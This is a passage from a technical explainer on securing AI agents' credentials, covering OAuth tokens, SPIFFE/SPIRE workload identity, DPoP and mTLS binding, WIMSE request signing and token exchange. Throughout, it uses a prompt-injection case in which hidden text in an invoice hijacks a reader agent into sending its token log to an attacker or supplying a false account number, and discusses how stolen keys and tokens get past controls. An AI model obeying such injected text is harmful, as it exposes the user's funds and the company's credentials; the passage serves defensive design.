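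Detailed permissions are also harder to deploy than scopes. Each service can define its own types of detail, and Zehavi (2026) observes that clients have no standard way to find out what they are. Developers have to agree on the fields with each service separately. Zehavi's *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* proposes a standard way for clients to look up this information, and error messages that identify missing details.

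Someone also has to turn "pay this invoice" into an amount, a payee and an invoice number. Kasselman and colleagues expect this to happen in a planning step before the agent requests access, but do not specify a method in their draft. Letting the model fill in the fields is convenient but would bring back the danger of the false account number. At Dana's company, ordinary code could look up the payee and amount, so the model would supply only the invoice number.

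### Tokens that the service has to look up

An authorization server can also issue an opaque token, typically a long random string with no readable contents. When the bank receives one, it sends the string to the authorization server in a lookup called introspection. The server returns whether the token is active and, if so, its scope, audience and user.

A JWT is usually faster to check than a token that requires introspection. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, part of the documentation for the Authlib software library, says a JWT saves the service one network request each time a client uses the token. This matters for an agent that opens thousands of documents a night, but hardly at all for a single payment. If the authorization server fails, services that rely on introspection can't check new requests, while services that use JWTs can keep accepting existing tokens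 until they expire.

A stolen opaque token reveals less than a stolen JWT. A thief who copies the payments agent's JWT can read Dana's identifier and perhaps the supplier's name and the amount. The authorization server can encrypt the JWT or leave out sensitive claims, but Kasselman and colleagues prefer opaque tokens where an organisation wants to minimise disclosure. Two services that receive the same `sub` value can also combine their records of Dana's activity. Bertocci suggests giving each service a different identifier for the same person where this is a concern. Introspection also reduces privacy, because the authorization server can see when and where agents use their tokens.

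The authorization server also has more control over an opaque token. With a JWT, the server decides what to authorize only once, when it issues the token. If the company discovers a minute later that the payments agent has been hijacked, the bank will still accept the agent's five-minute token for another four minutes unless the bank receives a separate cancellation notice. With introspection, the server can mark an opaque token inactive, and the bank will reject it at the next lookup. Dana's company might reasonably use JWTs for the document store, where speed matters more, and opaque tokens for the bank.

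### Refresh tokens

A short-lived token can expire before a long job is done. If Dana asks an agent to pay forty approved invoices overnight, she cannot log in every five minutes to approve another token. To avoid this, the authorization server can give the agent a refresh token along with the first access token. When the access token expires, the agent sends the refresh token to the authorization server and gets a new access token without involving Dana. The agent never sends the refresh token to the bank, so a break-in there won't expose it.

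But a refresh token may last for weeks, so the agent once again holds a long-lived secret. Lodderstedt and colleagues explain that refresh tokens attract attackers because each one represents all the access the user granted to the client. A thief who can use one can keep obtaining new access tokens, which is why the theft of refresh tokens in the Drift case was so serious. An attacker who has hijacked an agent doesn't need to copy the refresh token if the agent's program renews its access automatically, because the attacker can keep making requests through the agent long after the first five minutes.

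The authorization server must accept a refresh token only from the client that received it, so someone who steals the token also needs that client's credential. This offers little protection if the agent keeps its client secret in the same file as its refresh token.

Clients that have no credentials of their own need another safeguard, which can be either binding the refresh token to a key or rotation. With rotation, the authorization server issues a new refresh token each time the client uses the old one. If a thief and the real agent both use the same token, the server detects the second attempt. The server cannot determine which of them is the thief, so it cancels the current refresh token, and the agent has to ask Dana for approval again. Rotation does not reveal the theft if the agent has finished its work and never uses its copy.

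Refresh tokens should also expire after a period without use. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a server that extends a refresh token's life as long as the client uses it at least once every seven days. Under that rule alone, a thief who used the token once a week could keep access indefinitely.

Lodderstedt and colleagues require authorization servers to assess the risk before issuing a refresh token to any client. The payments agent does not need a refresh token because Dana's single invoice takes only a few minutes. The reader does not need one for its nightly check either, because it can prove its identity again whenever it needs a new access token. But if it proves its identity with a stored client secret, the company still has to protect that long-lived secret.

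## How does an agent get an identity without a stored secret?

Dana's company could move the reader's client secret to a vault, a service that releases secrets to approved programs, but the reader would then need a credential for the vault. This is the first-secret problem. A program normally needs an earlier credential to fetch a short-lived one. The SPIFFE project's book on this problem, *Solving the bottom turtle*, is named after the story in which the world rests on a turtle, which rests on another turtle, and so on down.

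Many companies accept the stored secret. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes agents that identify themselves with a static client ID and client secret. The agents run on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines.

An agent can get an identity without presenting a secret because other systems already hold evidence about it. The operating system records which program is running and under which account, and the cloud provider records which machines it rents to the company. SPIFFE uses this evidence to give a workload, which is a running program, an identity based on where and how it runs.

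### Names and trust domains

A SPIFFE ID looks like a web address. The payments agent's might be:

```
spiffe://company.example/payments-agent
```

The first part, `company.example`, is the trust domain, which covers all the programs whose identities one authority signs. The rest is a path that names the program. Administrators decide what the path means, so it can describe a team and a service or be a random string. Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one identifier, which must stay the same while the identity exists, because permissions and logs depend on it.

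No central body registers trust domain names, so two companies could both choose "production". Each signs with its own keys, so neither could impersonate the other, but they could not connect their systems. SPIFFE advises organisations to avoid such clashes by basing the name on an internet domain they own.

Anyone can write down a SPIFFE ID, so a program proves that an ID belongs to it with a SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document (SVID). An SVID is a short-lived certificate or token that contains the ID and the signature of the trust domain's authority.

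### From start-up to first call

SPIRE, the reference implementation of SPIFFE, has a central server that signs identities and a helper program on each machine. Its documentation calls the helper an "agent", but "node daemon" is less confusing because the program has nothing to do with AI.

Before the payments agent can get an identity, an administrator has to register it. According to SPIFFE's *Registering workloads*, a registration entry has three parts:

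| Part | Example for the payments agent |
|---|---|
| SPIFFE ID | `spiffe://company.example/payments-agent` |
| Parent ID | The SPIFFE ID of the node daemon on the payments machine |
| Selectors | Runs in the Kubernetes namespace `payments`, under the service account `payments-agent` |

Selectors are properties that a program must have to receive the identity. A namespace is a named section of a Kubernetes system, and a service account is an account for programs. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes what happens next on a machine rented from Amazon's cloud service, AWS:

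1. The SPIRE server starts and creates the certificate it will use to sign identities.
2. The node daemon starts on the payments machine. It gets a document from AWS that identifies the machine and sends it to the server.
3. The server asks AWS to confirm that the document is valid, then issues the daemon an SVID of its own. This step is called node attestation.
4. The daemon uses its SVID to fetch the registration entries for programs that may run on its machine.
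5. The daemon creates a key pair for each of those programs, gets the server to sign a certificate for the public key and stores the result.
6. The daemon opens the Workload API, a connection point that programs on the same machine can use.
7. The payments agent starts and asks the Workload API for an identity. It sends no password.
8. The daemon asks the operating system which process is calling, then looks up that process's properties. This step is called workload attestation.
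9. If the properties match the payments agent's entry, the daemon gives the agent its SVID and private key.

The agent can then make its first authenticated call. Any local program can ask for an identity in step 7, and *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) explains that the Workload API is unauthenticated by design. Requiring a password would bring back the first-secret problem. The daemon relies on what the operating system reports about the caller, so the caller cannot simply claim to be the payments agent. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that SPIRE can also check which container image (the packaged software that someone deployed) a program came from.

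The daemon must also be able to recognise the real SPIRE server, so the administrator installs the server's public certificate, which is not secret, with the daemon. If no cloud platform can confirm the identity of the machine, SPIRE can verify it using a private key held in a security chip. Failing that, the administrator can give the daemon a join token, a secret that works only once. The token is still a first secret, but it is useless to a thief once the daemon has used it.

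### What attestation depends on

With SPIRE, the company no longer has to protect a password for each agent, but it has to trust the SPIRE server, the cloud provider and each machine's operating system. An attacker who controls the server's signing keys can create any identity in the trust domain. An attacker who controls one machine's operating system can give the daemon there false information and take its stored keys. The server sends each daemon only the entries for its own machine, which limits the theft to those identities. Dana's company should therefore run the reader, which opens strangers' documents, on a different machine from the payments agent.

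If an entry's selectors require only a certain user account, every program running under that account can get the identity. This matters most for agents that can run shell commands, because the commands often run under the agent's own account and in its own container. A hijacked reader agent could use a command to call the Workload API and copy the agent's private key. The company can reduce this risk by running shell commands in a separate container whose properties match no registration entry.

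SPIRE also takes work to run. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a different identity protocol for agents, objects that SPIRE needs its own servers and certificate authorities. That is a lot of infrastructure for three agents, but a company that already uses SPIRE for other software can register its agents in the same system.

### Renewal and the three kinds of SVID

The *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* gives default lifetimes of one hour for certificates, five minutes for JWTs and 24 hours for the server's signing keys. The node daemon replaces certificates before they expire, and KubeDojo's training course *Module 4.8* notes that programs do not have to restart. This avoids a common problem with API keys, where staff leave leaked keys valid because replacing them could break a system. Kasselman and colleagues also treat each renewal as a chance to check the agent and its environment again.

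SPIFFE defines three kinds of SVID, and only the JWT-SVID is a bearer credential:

| | X.509-SVID | JWT-SVID | WIT-SVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Certificate | Signed token | Signed token containing the holder's public key |
| Works for anyone who copies it? | No | Yes | No |
| Normal use | Authenticating a connection | Authenticating a request | Authenticating a request |
| Usual lifetime | Minutes to hours | Seconds to a few minutes | Minutes to hours |

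An X.509-SVID is a certificate in the same format that secure websites use. Its main drawback, as is usual with mTLS, is that an intermediary breaks the link to the original caller.

A JWT-SVID can pass through an intermediary, but whoever receives it can use it. SPIFFE's *WIT-SVID* warns that a service could forward a caller's JWT-SVID to other services and appear to be the caller. The token's audience claim limits where this works, and a very short lifetime limits how long it works.

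The WIT-SVID, named after the Workload Identity Token, combines the advantages of the other two. The caller sends it with a request, along with a fresh proof that it holds the matching private key. The format is new, and SPIFFE still labels the specification "incubating". SPIRE has begun to add support for WIT-SVIDs, and its code documentation for version 1.15.2 on pkg.go.dev includes server settings for issuing them.

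### The coordinator calls the payments agent

When the coordinator asks the payments agent to pay Dana's invoice, the two can use their X.509-SVIDs to set up an mTLS connection:

1. The coordinator opens a connection. The two programs exchange fresh random values and compute a shared encryption key.
2. The payments agent sends its certificate, uses its private key to sign a record of the exchange so far, and asks for a certificate in return.
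3. The coordinator checks that the signature matches the certificate, that the company's SPIRE server signed the certificate and that it has not expired. It also checks that the SPIFFE ID is the payments agent's.
4. The coordinator sends its own certificate and signature, and the payments agent checks them in the same way.
5. The payments agent checks that the coordinator is on its list of permitted callers, then accepts the request.

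An eavesdropper can't replay an old exchange because the random values change each time. The fifth step is easy to leave out, but without it the payments agent would accept calls from any agent with a valid certificate from the company's SPIRE server, including a hijacked reader.

### Replacing the client secret

SPIFFE identifies the caller but doesn't decide what the caller may do. The reader still needs an OAuth access token for the document store. Schwenkschuster, Kasselmann and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth SPIFFE Client Authentication*, describe how a program can use its SVID in place of a client secret when it requests one. For its nightly check, the reader asks the Workload API for a JWT-SVID meant for the authorization server. Decoded, the claims might be:

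```
{
  "sub": "spiffe://company.example/reader",
  "aud": ["https://auth.company.example/"],
  "iat": 1796428800,
  "exp": 1796429100
}
```

The reader then includes the JWT-SVID in its token request, simplified here:

```
POST /token
Host: auth.company.example

grant_type=client_credentials
scope=documents:read
client_assertion_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:client-assertion-type:jwt-spiffe
client_assertion=(the reader's JWT-SVID)
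```

The authorization server checks the token's signature and expiry time, and confirms that the SPIFFE ID belongs to a registered client. It also checks that the token lists the authorization server as its only audience. If the token also listed the document store, an attacker who had compromised the store could copy the token and use it to request access tokens as the reader. When the checks succeed, the authorization server issues an ordinary access token, and the reader never needs a stored password.

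The same method works when a user approves the access. After Dana approves the payment, the payments agent can prove its identity with its SVID when it exchanges the authorization code for an access token. It can also use an X.509-SVID when it redeems a refresh token. A thief who stole the refresh token would then also need the agent's current private key, which changes with each new certificate.

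With X.509-SVIDs, the authorization server should trust only the signing keys of the company's trust domain, which it downloads from an address that an administrator has configured. It should check that address regularly because the keys change. It must not rely on its operating system's list of public certificate authorities because, as Schwenkschuster and colleagues point out, any authority on that list could then issue a certificate for any SPIFFE ID.

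*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes SPIFFE as established but says its use for OAuth logins is still an IETF draft. Schwenkschuster and colleagues list Keycloak, an open-source authorization server, as an implementation of the draft. The Janssen Project's authorization server also supports it, but the feature is off by default and doesn't yet accept WIT-SVIDs.

SVIDs can replace other stored secrets too. According to *AI Identity*, version 1.21 of HashiCorp's Vault, a widely used secret store, lets an agent log in with its SVID. An agent that must use an old service with a static API key can then fetch the key only when needed, though the key is as dangerous as before. The minutes of the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026) link to guides from OpenAI and Anthropic on workload identity federation, in which a program exchanges the identity it already has for access to the provider's service.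 An agent that calls its model this way doesn't need the kind of key that METR lost.

### Federation between organisations

If the bank has its own trust domain, `bank.example`, its programs can't check the payments agent's SVID until they have the public keys of the company that runs the agent. In SPIFFE federation, each organisation publishes its public keys at an agreed web address and downloads the other's. The bank's payment service and the company's payments agent can then set up an mTLS connection even though different authorities signed their certificates.

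Each organisation must use the other's keys only for names in the other's trust domain. Otherwise the company's SPIRE server could sign a certificate for one of the bank's own programs, and the bank would accept it.

Federation lets the bank verify a name, but the bank still has to decide which other claims to trust. SPIFFE gives the example of two trust domains that both use a role called "admin", where an admin in one should not automatically become an admin in the other. Claims about people need the same caution. If the payments agent's SVID included a claim that Dana had logged in, the bank would have to rely on the company for the truth of that claim, and an attacker who controlled the company's signing keys could make it about any employee.

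Both organisations also have to run compatible systems and agree beforehand to trust each other. That is reasonable for a company and its bank, but less so for an agent that finds a new supplier's agent online and needs to call it immediately. South argues that SPIFFE depends on knowing and controlling the infrastructure where a program runs, while agents often work across organisations that don't share that control. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports finding no existing design that combined agent identity and trust between organisations with checks on an agent's model and prompt.

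### Is an agent just a workload?

In their draft, Kasselman and colleagues classify agents as workloads. On this view, an agent is software, so it can use the identity systems companies already have for software. Lombardo, one of the draft's editors, complains in *Assembly Required* that proposals for agent identity kept starting from first principles despite nearly two decades of work on identity standards.

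Others in the IETF's workload identity group, WIMSE, have been more cautious. In the minutes of the *WIMSE Working Group Meeting* (2025), one speaker says that agents look like workloads but need things the group's standards do not cover. At the June 2026 meeting, Justin Richer, one of the group's chairs, speaking for himself, asked what it looks like "when your agent looks like a workload", which matters because agents can differ from ordinary workloads in several ways.

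Copies of the same agent may behave differently. *Agent Identity and Access Management*, a post by the software company Solo.io, gives a hypothetical example of four copies of a trading agent running on Kubernetes under the same service account. In common set-ups they share one SPIFFE ID, so if one starts buying cryptocurrency at 3 a.m., you can't tell from the logs which one it was. The post proposes giving each copy its own ID, ending in `/instance/001`, `/instance/002` and so on.

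The SPIFFE format already allows such IDs, but administrators can't write permissions for a copy that does not exist yet. *What 'is' Agent Identity?*, a later Solo.io post, argues that permissions should belong to the type of agent, while logs should record the individual copy. A copy may have less authority than its type allows, but never more. The draft by Schwenkschuster and colleagues offers one way to do this at an authorization server, where a client can register `spiffe://company.example/reader/*` so that every copy of the reader can log in under that entry. SPIFFE can therefore meet this objection with finer naming, so the objection gives little reason to invent a new kind of identity.

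It is harder to give separate identities to agents that share a workload. *What 'is' Agent Identity?* describes a system that loads agents into a pool of waiting worker programs, pauses them and may resume them in a different worker. The worker's SPIFFE ID shows that a request came from the pool but not which agent made it. DataRobot's *What a first-class agent identity actually is* adds that agents may start sub-agents that have no workload of their own for SPIRE to check. If Dana's reader and payments agent ran in one process, the operating system would report the same process for both, so SPIRE would give them the same identity. A hijacked reader could then use the payments agent's identity.

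In such systems, the platform that runs the agents has to track which one is active and confirm its identity. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) proposes a standard way to do this. Each agent gets its own permanent identifier, and the platform signs a statement that the agent can exchange for an access token. Carleton, who works at Anthropic, presents the proposal as an application of Kasselman and colleagues' framework, so the two sides disagree less than they first appear to. But the services that receive the tokens must trust the platform to keep its agents apart, because SPIRE has not checked each agent separately.

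Attestation also doesn't check what the agent's model has been told. South observes that a workload's identity confirms what it is, but an agent's behaviour matters too. The node daemon will keep renewing the reader agent's certificate after the malicious invoice hijacks that agent.

In the IETF draft *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, Ni and Liu (2026) suggest extending attestation so that an identity server could consider evidence about an agent's integrity and how its model was trained. They also propose a credential that ties the agent's identity to its owner's. Checking the model and the agent's standing instructions could reveal that someone had replaced either. It would not reveal the injection in Dana's invoice, because the hostile text arrives later, as ordinary input, and leaves the reader's model and standing instructions unchanged. The workload view is right about how an agent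 should prove its identity, but a valid identity is weak evidence that the agent is still following its user's wishes.

### Red Hat's two layers

Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes a demonstration that avoids making one identity do everything. SPIRE gives certificates to long-running services, while signed tokens name the user and the agent. In the example, a user called Alice asks an agent called `summarizer-tech` to summarise a document:

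| Call | Who the certificate identifies | Who the token or query names |
|---|---|---|
| Browser to user service | No client certificate | Alice |
| User service to agent service | User service | Alice, delegating to `summarizer-tech` |
| Agent service to document service | Agent service | `summarizer-tech` and Alice |
| Document service to policy engine | Document service | `summarizer-tech` and Alice |

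Alice logs in through Keycloak. When her request reaches the agent service, a helper program intercepts it and exchanges her login token at Keycloak for a new one that names both her and the agent. The agent's code doesn't handle the exchange. The document service checks the new token's signature and queries a policy engine, which applies access rules to determine whether to release the document.

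The policy engine allows access only if both Alice and the agent have permission. Alice belongs to the engineering and finance departments, and `summarizer-tech` may read documents from both, so she can use it to read either department's documents but not a personnel file. Kagenti, an open-source project for managing agents on Kubernetes, finds newly deployed agents and makes them available to users, but a new agent has no access until an administrator adds a rule for it. This lets the company deploy the same summarising software under several names with different permissions.

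Red Hat chose not to give each user a SPIFFE certificate because SPIRE registers programs when a company deploys them, while users log in and out all day. Keeping agents' names in tokens also allows several agents to work behind one service. If an agent runs as its own workload, Kagenti can give it its own SPIFFE identity.

The token in Red Hat's example puts the agent in the `sub` (subject) field and Alice in the `act` (actor) field. The token exchange standard reverses these, with the user as the subject and the agent as the actor. A service built to the standard would treat Alice as acting for the agent, so a company copying the design should swap the two.

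Red Hat correctly says that a compromised service cannot forge a token and that a thief with a stolen token cannot get past mTLS. But an attacker who takes over the agent service doesn't need to do either, because that service already has a valid certificate and receives genuine tokens for every user who delegates work through it. Until those tokens expire, the attacker can use them to request any document that both the named user and the agent may read.

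## How can a stolen token be made useless to the thief?

A bearer token works for anyone who has it, so the document store can't distinguish Dana's reader agent from a thief with a copy of the agent's access token. A sender-constrained token works only if the caller proves it holds a particular private key. The authorization server puts a hash of the agent's public key or certificate in the token, and the store checks that the caller's proof matches that hash. The agent never sends the private key, so a thief who finds only the token in a log can't use it.

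In a JWT, the hash goes in a claim named `cnf`, short for "confirmation". The authorization server's signature covers this claim, so the thief can't substitute a hash of their own key. If the token is opaque, the store gets the hash through introspection.

Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) argue in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* that binding tokens to keys is more robust than audience limits at stopping a compromised service from reusing the tokens it receives. They say many organisations have found audience limits too cumbersome. But Dana's company still needs both, because a hijacked reader holds the right key, and only the audience claim stops it from using its document-store token at the bank.

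### Tokens bound to a certificate

An agent that already has a certificate, such as an X.509-SVID from SPIRE, can have its tokens bound to it. Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, define the method, which works as follows for the reader:

1. The reader opens an mTLS connection to the authorization server, proving that it holds its certificate's private key.
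2. The authorization server hashes the certificate and puts the result in the token's `cnf` claim.
3. The reader opens an mTLS connection to the document store with the same certificate and sends the token over it.
4. The store hashes the certificate it received and compares the result with the hash in the token. If they differ, it must reject the request.

The new claim looks like this:

```
"cnf": {
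  "x5t#S256": "(hash of the reader's certificate)"
}
```

The store doesn't need to check who signed the certificate, because the hash already identifies it. An agent without SPIFFE can therefore create its own certificate. But the store must be set up in advance to ask for one, because the two programs exchange certificates before the reader sends its token.

A token bound to one certificate doesn't work with the certificate that replaces it, so the reader has to request a new token whenever SPIRE renews its certificate. This is a small inconvenience when tokens last five minutes and certificates last an hour, but an eight-hour token would be usable for an hour at most.

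### A signed proof for each request

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) binds a token to a key without using certificates. It suits programs that cannot easily use mTLS, such as apps that run in a web browser. The agent signs a short JWT, called a proof, for every request:

1. The reader's program generates a key pair.
2. It requests a token from the authorization server and attaches a proof, which contains the public key and a signature made with the private key.
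3. The authorization server checks the proof and puts a hash of the public key in the token's `cnf` claim, under the name `jkt`.
4. To open Dana's invoice, the program signs a new proof and sends it with the token.
5. The store checks the proof's signature, confirms that its public key matches the hash in the token, and compares the proof's claims with the request.

The proof for opening the invoice might decode to this:

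```
Header
{
  "typ": "dpop+jwt",
  "alg": "ES256",
  "jwk": (the reader's public key)
}

Claims
{
  "jti": "c81e5b20",
  "htm": "GET",
  "htu": "https://documents.company.example/invoices/1182",
  "iat": 1796378460,
  "ath": "(hash of the access token)",
  "nonce": "(value supplied by the document store)"
}
```

| Claim | Meaning | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| `jti` | A unique identifier for the proof | Using the same proof twice |
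| `htm` | The HTTP method, here a request to read | Using a proof for reading to write or delete |
| `htu` | The address of the request | Using the proof at another address |
| `iat` | The time of signing | Using an old proof |
| `ath` | A hash of the access token | Using the proof with a different token |
| `nonce` | A recent, unpredictable value from the service | Signing proofs in advance |

The nonce is optional. If the store requires one and the reader's proof lacks it, the store rejects the request and supplies a nonce for the next attempt. It can then send new nonces with its ordinary replies to avoid further failed requests.

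Without nonces, anyone who briefly controls the agent can sign proofs with future dates and copy them for later use. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who creates proofs on a work computer and later uses them on another machine, bypassing the bank's audit controls. Each proof contains a hash of one access token, so it becomes useless when that token expires. Services that don't use nonces should therefore avoid long-lived tokens.

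DPoP can also protect refresh tokens. If a client has no credentials of its own, the authorization server must bind the client's refresh token to the key in its proof. This helps even if the services the client calls don't support DPoP yet, because the refresh token usually lasts longest.

### Gateways and the lost caller

A gateway between the coordinator and the payments agent may decrypt each request and forward it over a new TLS connection. The payments agent then sees the gateway's certificate instead of the coordinator's. Campbell and colleagues don't specify how the gateway should pass on the details of the coordinator's certificate. The gateway can copy them into a header, but the payments agent then has to trust the gateway and ensure that nobody else can set that header.

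A DPoP proof can pass through a gateway because it is part of the request. But it shows only that the sender holds the key named in an OAuth token, and Fett and colleagues stress that it doesn't authenticate the client. The IETF's WIMSE group is therefore developing two ways for a workload to prove its identity inside the request. In June 2025 the design team thought it would have to choose one, according to the IETF's *WIMSE Workload to Workload* (2025), but by October 2026 the group was specifying both.

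Both methods use a Workload Identity Token (WIT), the general form of SPIFFE's WIT-SVID. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026) forbids using a WIT as a bearer token, so the caller must always prove it holds the private key.

### Workload proof tokens

*WIMSE Workload Proof Token* (Campbell and Schwenkschuster, 2026) describes a method modelled on DPoP. The coordinator sends its WIT in one header and a signed proof in another. The proof names the intended recipient, contains a unique identifier and a hash of the WIT, and expires within minutes or seconds.

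If the request also carries a token showing what Dana has authorised, the proof must include a hash of that token, so a gateway cannot swap in a different one. The hash doesn't stop another of the company's agents from stealing Dana's token and sending it with its own WIT and proof, so the payments agent must still check whether the caller named in the WIT may use the token.

The proof goes in the header that normally carries an OAuth access token, so a request can't carry both there. Campbell and Schwenkschuster intended this, because if a service accepted a bearer token as evidence of who was calling, an attacker could ignore the proof and steal the bearer token instead. Proof tokens therefore suit calls between the company's own agents, while an agent calling an ordinary OAuth service, such as the bank, would need DPoP or a certificate-bound token.

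The proof doesn't cover the body of the request. If the coordinator asks the payments agent to pay invoice 1182, a malicious gateway could change the number to 1190 and the proof would still be valid. DPoP has the same weakness. Detailed permissions would limit the damage at the bank, which would compare the altered request with the amount and payee in the access token.

### HTTP message signatures

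The WIMSE group's other method protects more of the request. Salowey and Sheffer (2026), in *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures*, have the caller sign the HTTP method, the path, the query (the part of a web address after a question mark), the WIT and a hash of the body. The coordinator's request might look like this, in simplified form:

```
POST /payments
Content-Type: application/json
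Content-Digest: (hash of the body)
Workload-Identity-Token: (the coordinator's WIT)
Signature-Input: "@method" "@path" "@query"
    "workload-identity-token" "content-type" "content-digest"
    created, expires, nonce, tag
    wimse-aud="https://payments-agent.company.example/payments"
Signature: (signature over everything listed above)

{"invoice": "1182"}
```

If the gateway changes the invoice number, the body no longer matches its hash. If the gateway also replaces the hash, signature verification fails. The signature does not cover the request's host name because gateways often rewrite it. Instead, the coordinator names the intended recipient in `wimse-aud`, and the payments agent checks that value against a list in its own settings.

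The recipient can sign its reply as well. When the reader sends the coordinator invoice details, a signed reply prevents a gateway from replacing the supplier's account number. The reply includes the nonce from the coordinator's request, so the gateway can't substitute an old reply to a different request. A caller can require a signed reply, but signing may be impractical for replies that are very large or sent in pieces. Signing doesn't help if the reader itself is hijacked, because it will put a valid signature on the attacker's account number.

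Salowey and Sheffer acknowledge that proof tokens are simpler and easier to adapt to systems that don't use HTTP, such as message queues. For payments, I expect protecting the message body to justify the extra complexity.

### The reader's token on an attacker's laptop

Suppose the reader's program writes its access token to a log file, and hidden text in an invoice gets the reader to send that file to an attacker. If it is a bearer token, the document store will accept it from the attacker's laptop.

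If the token is bound to the reader's certificate, the attacker needs an mTLS connection to use it. They can create a certificate and connect with it, but its hash won't match the one in the token. They could copy the reader's certificate, which isn't secret, but the connection will fail because they cannot sign with its private key.

An attacker who steals a DPoP-bound token can sign a proof with their own key. The signature is valid, but the key doesn't match the hash in the token, so the store rejects the request. In an example by Fett and colleagues, the error message is "Invalid DPoP key binding".

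If the attacker puts the reader's public key in the proof instead, the signature check fails. The attacker can also leave out the proof and present the token as an ordinary bearer token. A store that supports DPoP must reject it, but one that doesn't will probably ignore the `cnf` claim and accept the token. Even if the authorization server binds every token it issues, the binding gives no protection at services that don't check it.

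With the WIMSE methods, an attacker who finds the reader's WIT in the log can send it, but must also produce a new proof token or message signature. The recipient checks the signature on either one against the public key in the WIT, and the check fails because the attacker signed with a different private key.

| Method | What it needs | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate-bound token | mTLS to the service, or a trusted gateway that passes on certificate details | Use of a copied access token without the private key |
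| DPoP | A key pair, a proof for each request, and support at the authorization server and the service | Use of a copied access token without the private key or a fresh proof |
| Workload proof token | A WIT and a proof for each request | Use of a copied WIT without the private key or a fresh proof |
| HTTP message signature | A WIT and software that signs and checks HTTP requests | Use of a copied WIT without the private key or a fresh signature, and changes to the signed parts of a request |

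### When the thief copies the proof too

The log might contain the proof as well as the token, and a thief who acts quickly could then send both and repeat the reader's request. Fett and colleagues require services to accept a DPoP proof only for a limited time, preferably seconds or minutes. A service can also remember each proof's identifier during that time and refuse any proof that reuses one.

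That check is harder for a service that runs on several machines. If they don't share a list of used identifiers, the thief can send a copied proof to a machine that hasn't seen it. Partly for this reason, Salowey and Sheffer recommend checking for repeats but don't require it. Nonces alone don't solve the problem, because a service may accept the same nonce more than once. Campbell and Schwenkschuster also forbid programs from logging complete proof tokens by default.

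What a thief can do with a copied proof depends on what the agent signed. The address in a DPoP proof normally leaves out the query. If the document store uses addresses such as `/invoices?id=1182`, a copied proof for Dana's invoice would also work for invoice 1183 if the token permits access to both. An HTTP message signature would prevent this because it covers the query.

### An attacker on the agent's own machine

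All four methods assume that the attacker doesn't have the private key. But a hijacked reader that can run shell commands may be able to copy its key through SPIRE's Workload API. The attacker can then make valid proofs on a laptop until the certificate expires, up to an hour later by default. In one experiment with a credential broker, a stolen token still worked for an attacker who could present the victim's SVID.

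A company can prevent a key from being copied by storing it in hardware, such as a security chip or an isolated part of the processor. A program can send data to the hardware and get back a signature, but it can't read the key. Kasselman and colleagues recommend hardware storage where it is available but don't require it.

Hardware can't distinguish the reader's signature requests from those made by an attacker's code. Fett and colleagues warn that an attacker who can run code in a client can keep obtaining new DPoP proofs while the client is online. The attacker can send those proofs to a laptop to use with the stolen token. Requiring a nonce at least forces the attacker to keep returning for new signatures, so stopping the reader ends the attack.

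A thief may also be able to get a new token bound to their own key. Suppose the reader logs in to the authorization server with a JWT-SVID, which is a bearer credential. A thief who copies the JWT-SVID before it expires could use it to request an access token, attaching a DPoP proof signed with their own key. The authorization server would bind the new token to that key, and the token would work from the thief's laptop. If the server lets the reader log in only with its X.509-SVID, and binds the token to that certificate, the thief would also need the reader's private key.

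An attacker who controls only the text the reader's model sees doesn't need the key, because the reader's program will sign any permitted request the model makes.

The Drift attackers had deeper access because they were inside the cloud environment that held the tokens. Binding the tokens to private keys would have stopped the attackers from using copies on their own machines only if they couldn't also copy the keys. Even if the keys had been in hardware, the attackers might have been able to send requests from inside Drift's environment until Salesloft shut them out.

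## How is authority passed from one agent to the next?

To pay invoice 1182, the coordinator has to call the reader and the payments agent, and both need evidence that Dana asked for the work. Dana's web app sent the coordinator an access token with her request. The quickest solution is for the coordinator to forward that token to both agents, which then forward it to the document store and the bank.

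Forwarding works only if every recipient accepts the same token. A service that checks the audience will reject a token meant for the coordinator, and a token bound to the web app's private key is useless to everyone else. To make forwarding work, the company would have to list all the services in the audience claim and go back to bearer tokens. Each recipient could then do far more than its job requires:

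| Recipient | What it needs to do | What else it could do with Dana's token |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Open one invoice | Ask the bank for a payment |
| Document store | Return one invoice | Ask the bank for a payment |
| Payments agent | Request one payment | Open any document that Dana's token covers |
| Bank | Make one payment | Open the company's documents and call its agents |

An attacker who broke into any of these systems could act as Dana at the others until the token expired. The logs would also mislead investigators, because the token's `client_id` identifies the web app whichever agent sends it. Kasselman and colleagues call it an anti-pattern for a tool to forward an agent's token to the services behind it, because this makes credential theft and lateral attacks more likely.

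### Exchanging one token for another

With token exchange, an agent gives the token it received to the authorization server and asks for a different one for its next call. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define the request format, which the IETF published in 2020. The coordinator's request for a token to call the payments agent might look like this, in simplified form:

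```
POST /token
Host: auth.company.example

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token=(the token from Dana's web app)
subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
actor_token=(the coordinator's JWT-SVID)
actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
audience=payments-agent
scope=payments:create
```

| Field | Required? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
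| `grant_type` | Yes | Marks the request as a token exchange |
| `subject_token` | Yes | A token for the person or program on whose behalf the client is asking, here Dana |
| `actor_token` | No | A token for the party that will use the new token, here the coordinator |
| `subject_token_type`, `actor_token_type` | Yes, for each token sent | The kind of token, such as an access token or a JWT |
| `audience` | No | The name of the service that the client wants to call |
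| `resource` | No | The address of that service |
| `scope` | No | The permissions that the client wants |
| `requested_token_type` | No | The kind of token that the client wants back |

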